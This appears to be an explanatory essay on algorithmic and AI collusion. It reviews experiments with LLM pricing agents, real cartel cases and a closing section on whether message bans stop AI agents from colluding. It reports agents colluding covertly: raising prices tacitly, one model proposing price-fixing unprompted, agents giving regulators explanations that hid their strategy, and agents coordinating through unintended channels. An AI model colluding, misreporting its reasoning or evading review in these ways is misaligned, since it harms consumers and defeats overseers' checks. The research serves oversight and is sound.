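In a repeated market, agents can also signal and punish. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both firms in Calvano and colleagues' market, with a separate agent running each firm. Each round, an agent received the last 100 rounds of both firms' prices and its own sales and profit, along with notes it had written to itself the round before. The agents were not told how demand worked or that their competitor was a program, and they could not exchange messages.

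Fish and colleagues told all the agents to maximize long-run profit. In one version of the instructions, they also told the agents not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the other, they suggested trying risky or aggressive prices and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran 21 markets of 300 rounds with each version.

Prices ended up above the competitive price of 1.47 with both versions. With the second, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, and profits corresponded to a collusion index of about 0.55. With the first, prices were significantly higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price of 1.93, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first version, they consistently said that a lower price sells more, so the difference in wording did not affect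 prices by teaching the agents something new.

A merchant could easily write either version without thinking of collusion. When agents with different versions competed, the agent with the first version charged more but earned less than the agent with the second.

Later tests confirmed that wording matters but gave different price levels. In February 2026, the newer GPT-5.2 averaged 1.79 with the first version. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* repeats the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first version again led to higher prices, which exceeded the competitive level in 76% of markets but the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the second version, the average price was below the competitive level.

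### Fear of price wars

The agents' notes give some idea of why they kept prices high. Among more than 88,000 sentences, Fish and colleagues found 239 about price wars, 221 of which were about avoiding one. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so they tested whether such sentences affect prices. They went back to an early round of a finished market, erased an agent's notes, inserted a sentence such as a warning to avoid drastic price drops, and let the agent set its price again.

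Over about 3,000 such trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039. Erasing the old notes could have caused some of this rise, but when the researchers erased them and inserted advice to undercut instead, prices fell by 0.038, so the content of the notes matters. The effect is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices, though it comes from a single sentence in a single round.

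In practice, the agents punished price cuts mildly. With the first version of the instructions, an agent lowered its price by about 1 cent in the round after its rival's price fell by 10 cents, and about half of any change carried over to the next round. With the second version, it lowered its price by only a fifth of a cent.

Responses this weak would not deter a patient rival from cutting its price. Suppose both firms charge 1.80 and earn 0.327 a round, and one then cuts its price permanently to 1.60. At the stronger of the two rates, the other firm would eventually lower its price to about 1.76, and the firm that cut first would earn 0.347 a round, up from 0.327. A large cut might provoke a harsher response than these averages suggest. An experiment could test this by forcing one firm to make such a cut, as Calvano and colleagues did with their programs.

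Fish and colleagues interpret the agents' behaviour as reward and punishment, and the direction of the agents' responses supports this interpretation. But the agents seem to have overestimated the risk of a price war, given how their rivals behaved. This exaggerated belief may come from their training text, which would make the result partly a case of convergence, since two copies of a model would share the same belief. Fish and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which part of the training produces it.

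### Four firms and four models

Real competitors may buy their software from different companies, so *Who Leads and Who Collects* tests models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, both separately and together. It uses the four-firm market from the theory section, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. There were 11 combinations of models. In four, all the firms used the same model; in six, two firms used one model and two used another; and in one, each firm used a different model. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 rounds, without messages.

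| Market | Collusion index | Average price | Runs with settled prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
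| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT firms captured none of the monopoly gain because their prices usually drifted far above the monopoly level, leaving too few customers, not because they were competing. All four models were their companies' cheapest, with reasoning set to the minimum, so the ranking is weak evidence about stronger models from the same companies. GPT-5.2, for example, kept prices high and profitable in Fish and colleagues' market.

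Every Claude firm opened at exactly 2.50 and every Gemini firm at exactly 3.00, in all 220 cases for each model. Copies of the same model therefore chose the same price before seeing any others. The instructions allowed prices from 0 to 5, and 2.50 is the midpoint, which suggests that the limits gave Claude a focal point, much as the Greek markup ceilings did for shopkeepers. Focal points can also reduce profits. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stuck at 3.00 and each firm earned less than half of what it would have under competition, yet the agents described this in their notes as stable cooperation.

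In most markets with Claude or Gemini, prices fell during the first 30 rounds and then hardly moved. After round 30, Gemini firms lowered their price only 22% of the time in the round after a rival undercut them, and Claude firms 18% of the time. A rival could therefore usually undercut them slightly without retaliation.

DeepSeek undercut Gemini in the markets they shared, charging an average of 1.79 while Gemini charged 1.85. This small difference gave each DeepSeek firm an extra profit equal to about 28% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Across the pairings, DeepSeek earned the most of the three models that colluded, followed by Claude and then Gemini, which kept prices highest. GPT earned less than all three.

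*Who Leads and Who Collects* interprets this as price leadership, in which the leader holds a high price and the followers profit by charging slightly less. The division of profit fits this interpretation, but the price movements do not. Gemini opened higher on average than any other model, and its price was still the highest when it stopped falling, whereas BP led in Perth by raising its price and waiting for others to follow. Rivals also could not learn anything about Gemini's plans from its opening price, because it was the same in every market. The high prices look more like convergence followed by inertia than signalling, and the models retaliated too little in later rounds for punishment to explain them.

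### Dividing two markets

Sellers can also avoid competition by each taking a different product. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model run firms that could each make two goods. In each of 50 rounds, the firms chose how much of each good to make, and the price of a good was 100 minus half its total quantity. One firm's unit costs were 40 for the first good and 50 for the second, and the other firm's were the reverse. The models saw 15 rounds of market history but not each other's profits, and could not send messages.

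If each firm best responds to the other in a single round, it makes 46.7 units of its cheaper good and 26.7 of the other, and earns 1,444. If each makes only its cheaper good and supplies the monopoly quantity of 60, it earns 1,800. A firm that then returned to the other market could sell 20 units there at a price of 60 and earn an extra 200 in that round. By the patience condition, staying out is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least

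200 / (2,000 − 1,444) ≈ 0.36

In one market run by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the firms divided the goods completely among themselves. *Consumer surplus*, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, fell to 73% of the competitive level, close to the 67% it would reach if each firm supplied the monopoly quantity. Many of the six models Lin and colleagues tested divided the market, but only a few cut output enough to hurt consumers.

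Firms that had left a market never returned, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that the firms expected retaliation. But a firm might also drop its less profitable product without considering its competitor. The firms seem to have divided the markets by converging on a focal point, since each firm's costs show which good it should keep. Firms in another GPT-4.1 market did the same even when their costs were 49 and 50. Students in Kwasnica and Sherstyuk's auctions similarly divided two objects by bidding first on the one they valued more. An experimenter could test whether fear of retaliation kept the firms apart after the division by forcing one back into the other's market and observing the response.

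### How easily collusion breaks down

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that language models collude easily only when sellers are alike. They used a fairly small DeepSeek model in a market with the same demand and costs that Calvano and colleagues used, and ran each version ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. Two agents whose instructions gave them a discount factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80. Two agents given a discount factor of zero charged a competitive price of 1.47. A patient agent paired with an impatient one reached 1.62.

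Fish and colleagues had also tried to make agents less patient by telling them that early profit is better than late profit, but the agents' prices barely changed. An explicit discount factor of zero is a much stronger instruction.

In another version, one of two patient agents could not see its competitor's prices, and the average price fell to 1.58. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, that agent stayed at 1.60. The other tried 1.65 early on, and when its competitor did not follow, it settled at 1.55 to win more customers. Prices should fall like this if sellers rely on signals or punishment, since neither works on an agent that cannot see its competitor's prices.

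Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion disappears when there are five sellers, whose price was only 3% above the competitive level. However, they measured this against the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, and that price falls as sellers are added. The demand formula from the theory section gives the correct benchmarks:

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Agents' price | Share of the gap between the two |
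|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 0.26 |

Five sellers therefore charged about 15% more than the competitive price, even though their prices never settled and the table gives the lowest of the five. Extra sellers weakened collusion, but less than Keppo and colleagues suggest. The result for three sellers may be partly due to luck, because the monopoly price is a round number that would stand out anyway.

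Tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini also cast doubt on the claim that collusion is fragile. Two patient agents charged 2.31, so far above the monopoly price that their collusion index was only about 0.14. A patient and an impatient agent averaged 2.00. If both charged about that much, their index was 0.96. The difference in patience lowered the price, as Keppo and colleagues say, but it brought the sellers closer to the monopoly price. When one of two patient agents could not see the other's prices, they still averaged 2.09. Punishment can hardly explain a price that high, and a shared habit of overpricing seems more likely.

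Collusion broke down when a language model faced a Q-learning program that had trained against another Q-learning program. In one run, the language model held its price at 1.59 and wrote that it hoped to foster cooperation. If its notes reflect its reasons, holding the price was an attempt to signal. The Q-learning program kept jumping between prices, and the language model eventually cut its own to 1.51. A longer test might have ended differently, because these markets lasted at most 1,000 rounds, while Calvano and colleagues' programs needed thousands to adapt to a new partner.

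The same model can also collude or compete depending on how a company sets it up. Bichler and colleagues studied a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Agents that chose a price every round after seeing the full price history, including their competitor's, could keep prices high. Others saw only a summary of their own profits and, every 25 rounds, chose how often to charge each possible price. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level. The two setups differ in several ways, so it is unclear how much hiding the competitor's prices contributed. The second is cheaper to run because it needs far fewer calls to the model, so some companies might choose it for reasons unrelated to competition.

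### What a shared model adds

Two sellers that use the same model have an advantage in their first round, when they have no other way to coordinate. In the four-firm experiment, two Claude firms would both have opened at 2.50 even with messages banned and prices hidden.

Later on, sharing a model seems to matter less. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the collusion index averaged 0.40 in markets with one model and 0.31 in mixed markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with both Gemini and Claude colluded more than markets with either model alone, but this result is uncertain because the experiment compared many combinations. The clearest drop came in markets with all four models. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats Lin and colleagues' experiment with other models, including pairs from different companies, before testing ways to control the models. *Who Leads and Who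 Collects* reports that its same-model pairs colluded no more than its mixed pairs.

Two different models are at a disadvantage when each makes only one choice, but in a repeated market they can watch each other and adjust. Keppo and colleagues paired their usual model with a smaller one from the same family. The pair took 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two copies of the larger model, but the final price was almost the same. Using the same model may therefore help sellers agree sooner without raising the final price.

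The result also depends on which model the firms share. Four Claude firms colluded effectively because the model's habits suited the market, while four GPT firms shared habits that kept their prices drifting.

### Silence and messages

Language models that can send messages sometimes use them to fix prices. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business alongside competing agents. Without being prompted to collude, the model proposed common prices to them and later noted to itself that "my pricing coordination worked". This was explicit collusion, but a single episode cannot show how much the messages raised prices, because the agents might have reached high prices without them.

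In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of communication in four simple games where two agents each chose whether to cooperate. The agents, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, had instructions to be either cooperative or selfish. Some could write to each other in English, and some could not communicate. Others had to communicate by sending ten numbers, which were still a message channel even though they had no agreed meaning.

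The numbers were far from random. In single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, their entropy was 39% of the maximum, compared with 96% when agents wrote numbers without being asked to communicate. Buscemi and colleagues take this as a sign of structured signalling, but entropy would also be low if an agent always sent the same ten digits, which would tell its partner nothing. It would be better evidence if partners acted differently depending on the numbers they received.

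Messages did little to increase cooperation in the single-round games. They had no visible effect in one game, and in another, English messages reduced cooperation between a cooperative agent and a selfish one. But in Andres's experiment, a minute of chat made students much more likely to cooperate in the first round. Messages may have had less effect on the agents because their instructions specified what sort of player to be, while the students were free to change their minds after talking.

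Messages probably matter most where agents do badly without them. In Fonseca and Normann's markets, chat helped groups of four students more than pairs, who already colluded fairly well in silence. By the same reasoning, four Claude firms, with an index of 0.79 without messages, have little to gain from talking. Four DeepSeek firms, at 0.24, could gain much more, as could a group with one firm per model.

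## What happened when rules limited what rivals could see or say

Besides forbidding companies to talk, regulators have tried to make coordination harder by stopping airlines from publishing fares early, limiting the amounts bidders can offer, hiding bidders' names, and ending a petrol retailer's access to its rivals' prices. Each change left something else visible, so the results give some idea of what the companies had been relying on. Airline fares fell for a while and then rose again, signalling in spectrum auctions seems to have declined, and petrol margins in Melbourne rose by about half.

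### Fares that nobody could buy yet

In the late 1980s, almost every American airline sent its fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which the large airlines owned. ATP sent each day's changes to all the airlines and to travel agents' computer booking systems. An airline could give a fare a *first ticket date*, when it would supposedly go on sale, or a *last ticket date*, when it would supposedly end. Airlines could change or ignore these dates.

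According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), the airlines used first ticket dates to negotiate fare increases. One airline would file a higher fare on certain routes, with a first ticket date in the future. Rivals filed the same fare and date if they agreed, or a counterproposal if they didn't. If the date approached before they had reached agreement, the airlines postponed it, sometimes for weeks. A Continental employee explained that an increase could wait "until we have the full cooperation" of the other airlines.

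The airline that proposed an increase lost no customers, because nobody charged the higher fare until everyone was ready. Unlike the announcements in MacLeod's theory, the airlines' dates were cheap talk, and 54% of them were wrong. The dates were still useful because each airline could see whether the others had filed the same fare and, on the day, whether they charged it.

The airlines also used the system to punish discounts. In April 1989, American offered cheap fares on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended them to all of its own flights. American matched Delta, but with a last ticket date only a few days away. It also filed a version that would start later and apply to only two flights. It then filed the same cheap fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same last ticket date and footnote code as on the Chicago route.

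A Delta employee called the Atlanta fares "obvious retaliation". Delta restricted its discount to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. The price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138 for many travellers. American used the footnote code to tell Delta which dispute the attack was about, just as USWest used the last three digits of its bid in Waterloo to tell its target.

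The department counted more than fifty agreements of this kind. An economist working for it estimated that one of them cost passengers at least $11 million on 29 of the 400 routes it affected. No court tested these claims, because all eight airlines and ATP settled, the last of them in 1994.

For ten years, the settlement banned first ticket dates and allowed last ticket dates mainly for sales that airlines advertised to the public. It also banned codes that linked one fare to another and fares that served only to communicate, such as a higher fare listed beside an otherwise identical lower one. Airlines could still see and respond to each other's current fares. American could still have cut its fares to Atlanta to punish Delta, but it could not have labeled the cuts to show why. The department expected this restriction to make punishment riskier, since other airlines might mistake the cuts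 for a new round of discounting.

One traveller, who also owned airline shares, objected that advance notice of fares had helped with planning cheap trips. The Department of Justice replied that these fares had changed too often to be useful and that many had never gone on sale. It said it had not brought criminal charges because regulators had once required airlines to file fares in advance, so it would have been hard to prove that the airlines used the system intending to fix prices.

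The settlement seems to have done little for passengers. Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared markets that the case was more and less likely to affect. Fares fell in response to the investigation but rose after the settlement, and airlines sold fewer tickets in the affected markets. The number of other markets in which the same airlines met also temporarily became less important. Airlines that meet on many routes can punish each other on any of them, so the recovery in this factor's importance suggests that they could do so without footnote codes. Miller concludes that the case had "at best a temporary effect". The timing suggests that the airlines were more cautious while under investigation and that the new rules achieved little.

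At least one airline apparently replaced ticket dates with *travel dates*, which limit when a passenger can fly. The settlement allowed travel dates, although the Department of Justice had warned in 1994 that airlines might start using them to coordinate. According to Fox News' *American pays 3m to resolve fare case*, American published fares with stricter advance-purchase rules for future travel only, which reduced its risk. Passengers who wanted to fly soon could presumably still buy on the old terms while American waited for its competitors to respond. The department filed a petition over the alleged violations four days before the ten-year order was due to expire. According to its *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc*, American agreed in 2004 to pay $3 million and could no longer use travel dates when starting or matching a fare increase.

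Companies in other industries also seem to replace one form of communication with another. Harrington cites research which found that public disclosures can replace private talks, and that where enforcement against cartels had become more effective, companies made more statements on earnings calls that could help them coordinate.

Rivals can also keep coordinating after they are no longer allowed to talk, as the students did when they lost their chat window. *Collusive Duopoly* (2007) examines an agreement between Aloha and Hawaiian Airlines to reduce the number of seats on flights between the Hawaiian islands. After the agreement expired, tacit collusion may have been enough to keep fares high. Fares fell in a price war after a third airline entered the market.

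### Fixed bids and hidden bidders

After the coded bids of 1996–97, the FCC made bidders in its spectrum auctions choose from a fixed menu, typically of nine amounts, instead of typing in a figure. The lowest amount was the minimum bid, and the others were about 10%, 20% and so on above it. In 2008, the FCC also hid bidders' identities until the auction was over.

*Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) calls coded digits mechanically impossible under the first change. A bidder could still signal through its choice among the nine amounts on the menu. Each choice carries up to 3.2 bits, so three bids could name any of the 493 markets in the 1996–97 auction. But each step up the menu adds about $30,000 to a $300,000 bid, whereas USWest's coded digits added $378. The menu thus made codes far more expensive, which probably had much the same effect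 as making them impossible.

The rules did not prevent retaliation. In the 2006 auction, T-Mobile had held the top bid for Hawaii for about sixty rounds when a small company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. T-Mobile retook Hawaii in round 117 and in the same round made its only bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had long been the top bidder. Cavalier retook Columbia in the next round and stayed out of Hawaii for the rest of the auction.

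The FCC nearly hid bidders' identities in that auction. It had decided to hide them if the total amount of spectrum that bidders were eligible to bid for was less than three times the amount on sale, which it treated as a sign of weak competition. The ratio was 3.04. If identities had been hidden, T-Mobile would not have known who had bid on Hawaii or where it could hurt that company.

In 2008, bidders saw only the highest bid on each licence. MetroPCS had opposed this rule, arguing that small firms needed to know who else was bidding because this reassured their lenders about what a licence was worth. Peter Cramton, who had helped document the retaliation of 1996–97, also opposed it, arguing on behalf of AT&T that anonymous bidding would make the auction less efficient.

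Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions held under different rules:

| Auction | Fixed menu of bids | Identities hidden | Average price per person covered, per MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| C block, 1995–96 | No | No | $1.33 |
| Auction 35, 2000–01 | Yes | No | $4.18 |
| Advanced wireless, 2006 | Yes | No | $0.54 |
| 700 MHz, 2008 | Yes | Yes | $1.28 |

The study looked for retaliatory bids and for *jump bids*, which are much higher than necessary and can show how badly a bidder wants a licence. Its data suggest that the new rules limited tacit collusion.

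This is weak evidence about either rule on its own, because the FCC also introduced minimum opening bids and restricted withdrawals, and the mobile-phone business changed a lot in those years. Some of any decline in jump bids would be automatic, because the menu stopped bidders from raising a price by more than about 90% in one round. Prices don't settle the question either. They were highest in an auction with visible identities, but differences in the licences and the state of the industry could easily outweigh any effect of the rules.

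Even so, the FCC's second change is more likely to succeed in the long run than the airline settlement, because a bidder in 2008 could not tell which rival to punish. Under the settlement, rivals could still see an airline's current fares, so the airline could use them to punish a rival without a code.

### Publishing the price of concrete

In theory, collusion is harder to sustain when sellers can offer secret discounts. In 1993, the Danish competition authority made such discounts harder to hide when it began to publish the actual prices that individual companies charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping to increase competition. Average prices for those grades rose by 15–20% within a year. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination? A Concrete Case* (Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Baltzer Overgaard, 1997) found that neither an upturn in business nor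 a shortage of capacity could explain much of the rise, and concluded that publication had weakened competition.

Publishing prices removed the advantage of a secret discount, because competitors could now see it and respond. Buyers could see the prices too, but apparently did not gain enough from them to offset this effect. Suppliers did not have to send each other messages, because the authority told everyone the prices.

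### Coles loses sight of its rivals

The Danish result might suggest that regulators should hide sellers' prices from each other. Australia's competition regulator tried something close to this in 2014, when it sued five petrol retailers and Informed Sources, the private service through which Melbourne's petrol chains shared their prices. It alleged that the retailers could use the service to propose a price increase, watch the response, and withdraw the increase or punish rivals that did not follow. Coles left the service as part of the settlement.

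Coles lost its detailed, frequently updated data on the other chains' prices, but they could still follow Coles' prices because Informed Sources began collecting them by hand from Coles stations and passing them on to its remaining subscribers. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, estimate that margins then rose by 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its rivals. Coles also began to change its prices less often than the others.

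Coles seems to have raised its prices because knowing less about its rivals' prices committed it to its own. The two-firm market from the pricing experiments shows how. If both sellers choose their prices at the same time, each charges 1.47 and earns 0.223 a round. If one seller has to fix its price first, and the other sees it before choosing, the first seller knows that if it charges more, the other will too. Its best price is about 1.64, and the other's best response is about 1.54. The first seller earns 0.237, 6% more than before, and the second earns 0.295, 32% more.

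The first seller could not achieve this just by promising to charge 1.64. If it could see its rival charging 1.54 and respond at once, it would do better to cut its price to about 1.50. The rival would then cut its price too, and both would return to 1.47. A seller that cannot see its rival's price cannot make that first cut in response. Its rivals know this, so they can raise their prices without much fear that it will undercut them.

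Byrne and colleagues found the same pattern in Melbourne. Coles lost a third of its market share, while its rivals' shares grew by an average of 45%. Daily profits rose by an estimated 4% for Coles and 38–77% for its rivals. Together the retailers earned about A$33 million more a year because of a settlement that the regulator had intended to promote competition. The settlement also opened the service's data to drivers, which may have had an effect too, but that would not explain why Coles raised its prices most and lost customers to the others.

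This does not require collusion, because each seller in the example chooses the price that earns it the most in that round. Restricting information can therefore raise prices even when it weakens sellers' ability to reward and punish each other.

Prices fell when one of two patient DeepSeek agents could not see the other's prices. Yet in one run the agents ended at 1.60 and 1.55, close to the 1.64 and 1.54 that the example predicts. Hiding a rival's prices from one seller may push prices towards a level between competition and successful collusion. Customers gain if the sellers had been charging more than that and lose if they had been charging less. A regulator would need to know which case applies before deciding whether to restrict one seller's data, or else would have to restrict it for every seller at once.

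### Rules tested on AI sellers

Experimenters can run the same market with and without a rule, so they avoid many of the problems that make real cases hard to interpret. In experiments with AI sellers, they have mostly left prices or output visible and used rules to try to change what the sellers do with that information.

*Institutional AI* compares a written ban on collusion with outside enforcement. It uses the market from Lin and colleagues' study, in which two firms can divide two products between them. In one condition, the agents' instructions forbade collusion and market division. In another, a separate program checked public data on each firm's output and could issue warnings, take 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, or suspend the firm. Each round, the agents received a notice of their status and the penalties they faced.

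The researchers graded every run from 0 to 4 according to how far each firm specialized in one product and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with competition. Without any rule, 50% of runs reached grade 4. The written ban reduced this only to 44%, while enforcement reduced it to 6%. The average grades varied by model:

| Models | No rule | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
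| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

The written ban helped with two Grok agents and seems to have made matters worse with two GPT-5 Mini agents, though each figure comes from only 15 runs. Enforcement lowered the grade in all six rows.

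A fine deters a firm from colluding if its size multiplied by the chance of paying it is at least as large as the gain from colluding. In this market, dividing the products completely raises each firm's profit by 356 a round, to 1,800. A fine of 35% of that profit is 630, so it deters a firm that expects to pay it in at least 57% of the rounds in which it colludes. If the fine is 100% of that profit, the firm needs to expect it in only 20% of those rounds. The program issued 427 fines over 90 runs, and 81 runs had at least one penalty of some kind.

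These results probably overstate how much buyers would gain. The program punished specialization and concentration, and the researchers used the same two measures to judge collusion. A firm could satisfy both measures by making a little more of its weaker product and less of its stronger one, without lowering prices overall. Total profit fell by 16% under enforcement, but fines account for part of that drop.

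*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* measures prices directly, in a market with two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers. Under the instructions that had previously led to high prices, the price version of the collusion index was 0.57. A warning that someone was watching the market lowered it to 0.24. A hidden penalty, which grew as a seller continued to overcharge, lowered it to 0.08. The agents saw the penalty only as reduced profits, and their notes gave no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator.

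Adding a third seller that charged random prices around the old competitive level had the largest effect, pushing prices below the new market's competitive level. Each kind of experiment was run only seven times. The penalty also relied on the competitive and monopoly prices, which real regulators rarely know.

The warning worked better here than the written ban did in most rows of the table. The two experiments used different models, markets and wording, so it is hard to say why. Anto and Vazquez found in *Oversight is Not Compliance* that the model alone can make a large difference. They tested three kinds of oversight on pairs of sellers, in which a regulator either recorded prices without interfering, asked an agent to revise its price once, or vetoed prices.

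No kind of oversight worked best for every model, and the order of effectiveness reversed from one model to another. With Claude Sonnet 4, the veto brought prices down to the competitive level. With DeepSeek-Chat V3, a request for revision pushed them below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above it under all three kinds of oversight.

Anto and Vazquez trace the difference to how each model treated the regulator's price cap in its notes. DeepSeek used the cap as a target to overshoot. Claude presented the lower price as something it had discovered about the market on its own. GPT-5.4 mini stayed just under the cap, which may have become a focal point like the Greek limits on markups.

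Records were not enough to explain these strategies. Agents sometimes gave the regulator a justification that left out strategic reasoning in their private notes, and sometimes the notes did not reveal the strategy either. A mandatory yes-or-no disclosure was the clearest of the three sources, but it was not reliable for every model. An overseer may do better to test how an agent's prices respond to a rule than to ask the agent for an explanation.

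### Laws that reach coordination without talk

As of late 2026, several laws go further than banning secret agreements, but none clearly forbids sellers from watching each other's public prices and responding. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it, as it did in 2006 against Valassis, a printer of newspaper inserts. Harrington describes how the company's president had told analysts on a public call that Valassis would raise its price and stop trying to gain market share. European law treats the exchange of future prices between competitors as a restriction of competition in itself, while American courts weigh the effects of exchanging information case by case.

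When the Australian regulator brought the petrol case in 2014, it had to allege a contract, arrangement or understanding. Since 6 November 2017, section 45 of the Competition and Consumer Act has also covered a "concerted practice" that substantially lessens competition. This should make it easier to act against companies that cooperate through a shared data service without reaching an understanding. A concerted practice still requires some form of cooperation, as does the European category of the same name.

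Newer American rules focus on shared software. Since January 2026, California has banned the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and has made such cases easier to bring. The Department of Justice has settled with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, identifies three features that the department treats as grounds for action without proof of an agreement: private data from competitors, continuous feedback from that data into prices, and functions that discourage price cuts. However, a settlement is not a court ruling, and two sellers whose separate programs use only public prices would lack the first feature.

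Riemer, Tosato and colleagues argue that AI agents can already collude well enough to undermine laws that depend on explicit agreements. They propose requiring a model to pass a behavioural test before a company can let it make market decisions. Such a test would have to cover the company's planned instructions and oversight as well as the model, because the same rule has affected different models so differently.

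## Whether cutting off messages stops AI agents from colluding

A developer who runs several AI agents has more control over them than a regulator has over companies, and can decide what each agent sees, what it remembers and whom it can write to. Often some agents check the work of others, as when one agent writes software and another reviews it before anyone uses it. This fails if the reviewer goes along with the writer's mistakes, so an obvious precaution is to stop them from talking to each other. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and point out that many promising safety methods depend on AI systems not colluding.

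Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, argues that developers can prevent collusion even among systems far more capable than people. Some systems would compete to propose answers, and others would look for faults in them. One critic that did its job could expose a bad answer, so collusion would have to include every critic. Drexler lists six conditions that make this difficult:

- There are many agents.
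- The scheme fails if a single agent defects.
- The agents have different histories or opposing goals.
- Communication is limited.
- Each agent decides once and sees little of what the others do.
- The agents lack shared knowledge of their situation.

A simpler assumption is that agents which cannot talk cannot collude. It relies on only one of Drexler's six conditions, and the argument for it has three premises:

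1. Agents need a shared plan to collude.
2. They need messages to settle on a shared plan.
3. A message ban removes all messages.

If all three were true, a message ban would make collusion impossible. But each fails for at least one of the routes to coordination.

### Where the premises fail

Agents that coordinate by convergence do not need a shared plan. Two copies of the UCB pricing program kept prices near the top of the allowed range even though each ignored the other. Hammond and colleagues explain that decisions can be correlated through a common cause as well as through communication, and shared training is one such cause. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random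 from the 30 would have chosen the same name at least 35% of the time, although they could have chosen almost any name.

Agents do not always benefit from converging on the same behavior. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. Convergence leads to collusion only when the shared behavior happens to benefit the agents at someone else's expense.

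Agents that collude through reward and punishment need something like a plan, because their responses have to fit together, but Q-learning programs found workable responses by trial and error, without messages. Messages mainly help agents find such responses faster. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran with three to eight sellers, agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without any direct channel still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the matching alone does not prove it, since sellers with the same costs would also match at the competitive price.

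The third premise fails because actions can carry information. USWest used the last digits of a bid to tell McLeod which licence to leave alone. Actions and messages are even harder to separate when an agent's work consists of text. A reviewing agent has to read what the writing agent produced, so the developer cannot ban all words between them.

Developers can also overlook a channel. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a public experiment in which four agents were organizing an event together. One of them invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a suitable name, which the others took as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there wasn't one. Reid and colleagues overstate the case when they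 write that the belief spread without any message, because the agents shared a group chat and the first had asked for the list in words. Still, the file helped sustain the belief, and banning chat would not have removed the file. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that in recent incidents agents in settings meant to keep them independent coordinated through channels nobody had intended for that purpose.

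### What a message ban achieves

A message ban can still make collusion much harder, partly because most actions carry far less information than words. English carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a 100-word note holds about 500 bits. A reviewer who approves 90% of the work it sees can convey at most 0.47 bits per verdict on average. It would need more than a thousand verdicts to convey as much as the note, even if it ignored the quality of the work and chose every verdict to send the message.

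Agents that cannot send messages also lose the easiest way to agree on a plan, and this loss made a large difference to Fonseca and Normann's groups of four students. But messages have to be blocked from the start, because students who had already chatted kept their prices fairly high after losing the chat window.

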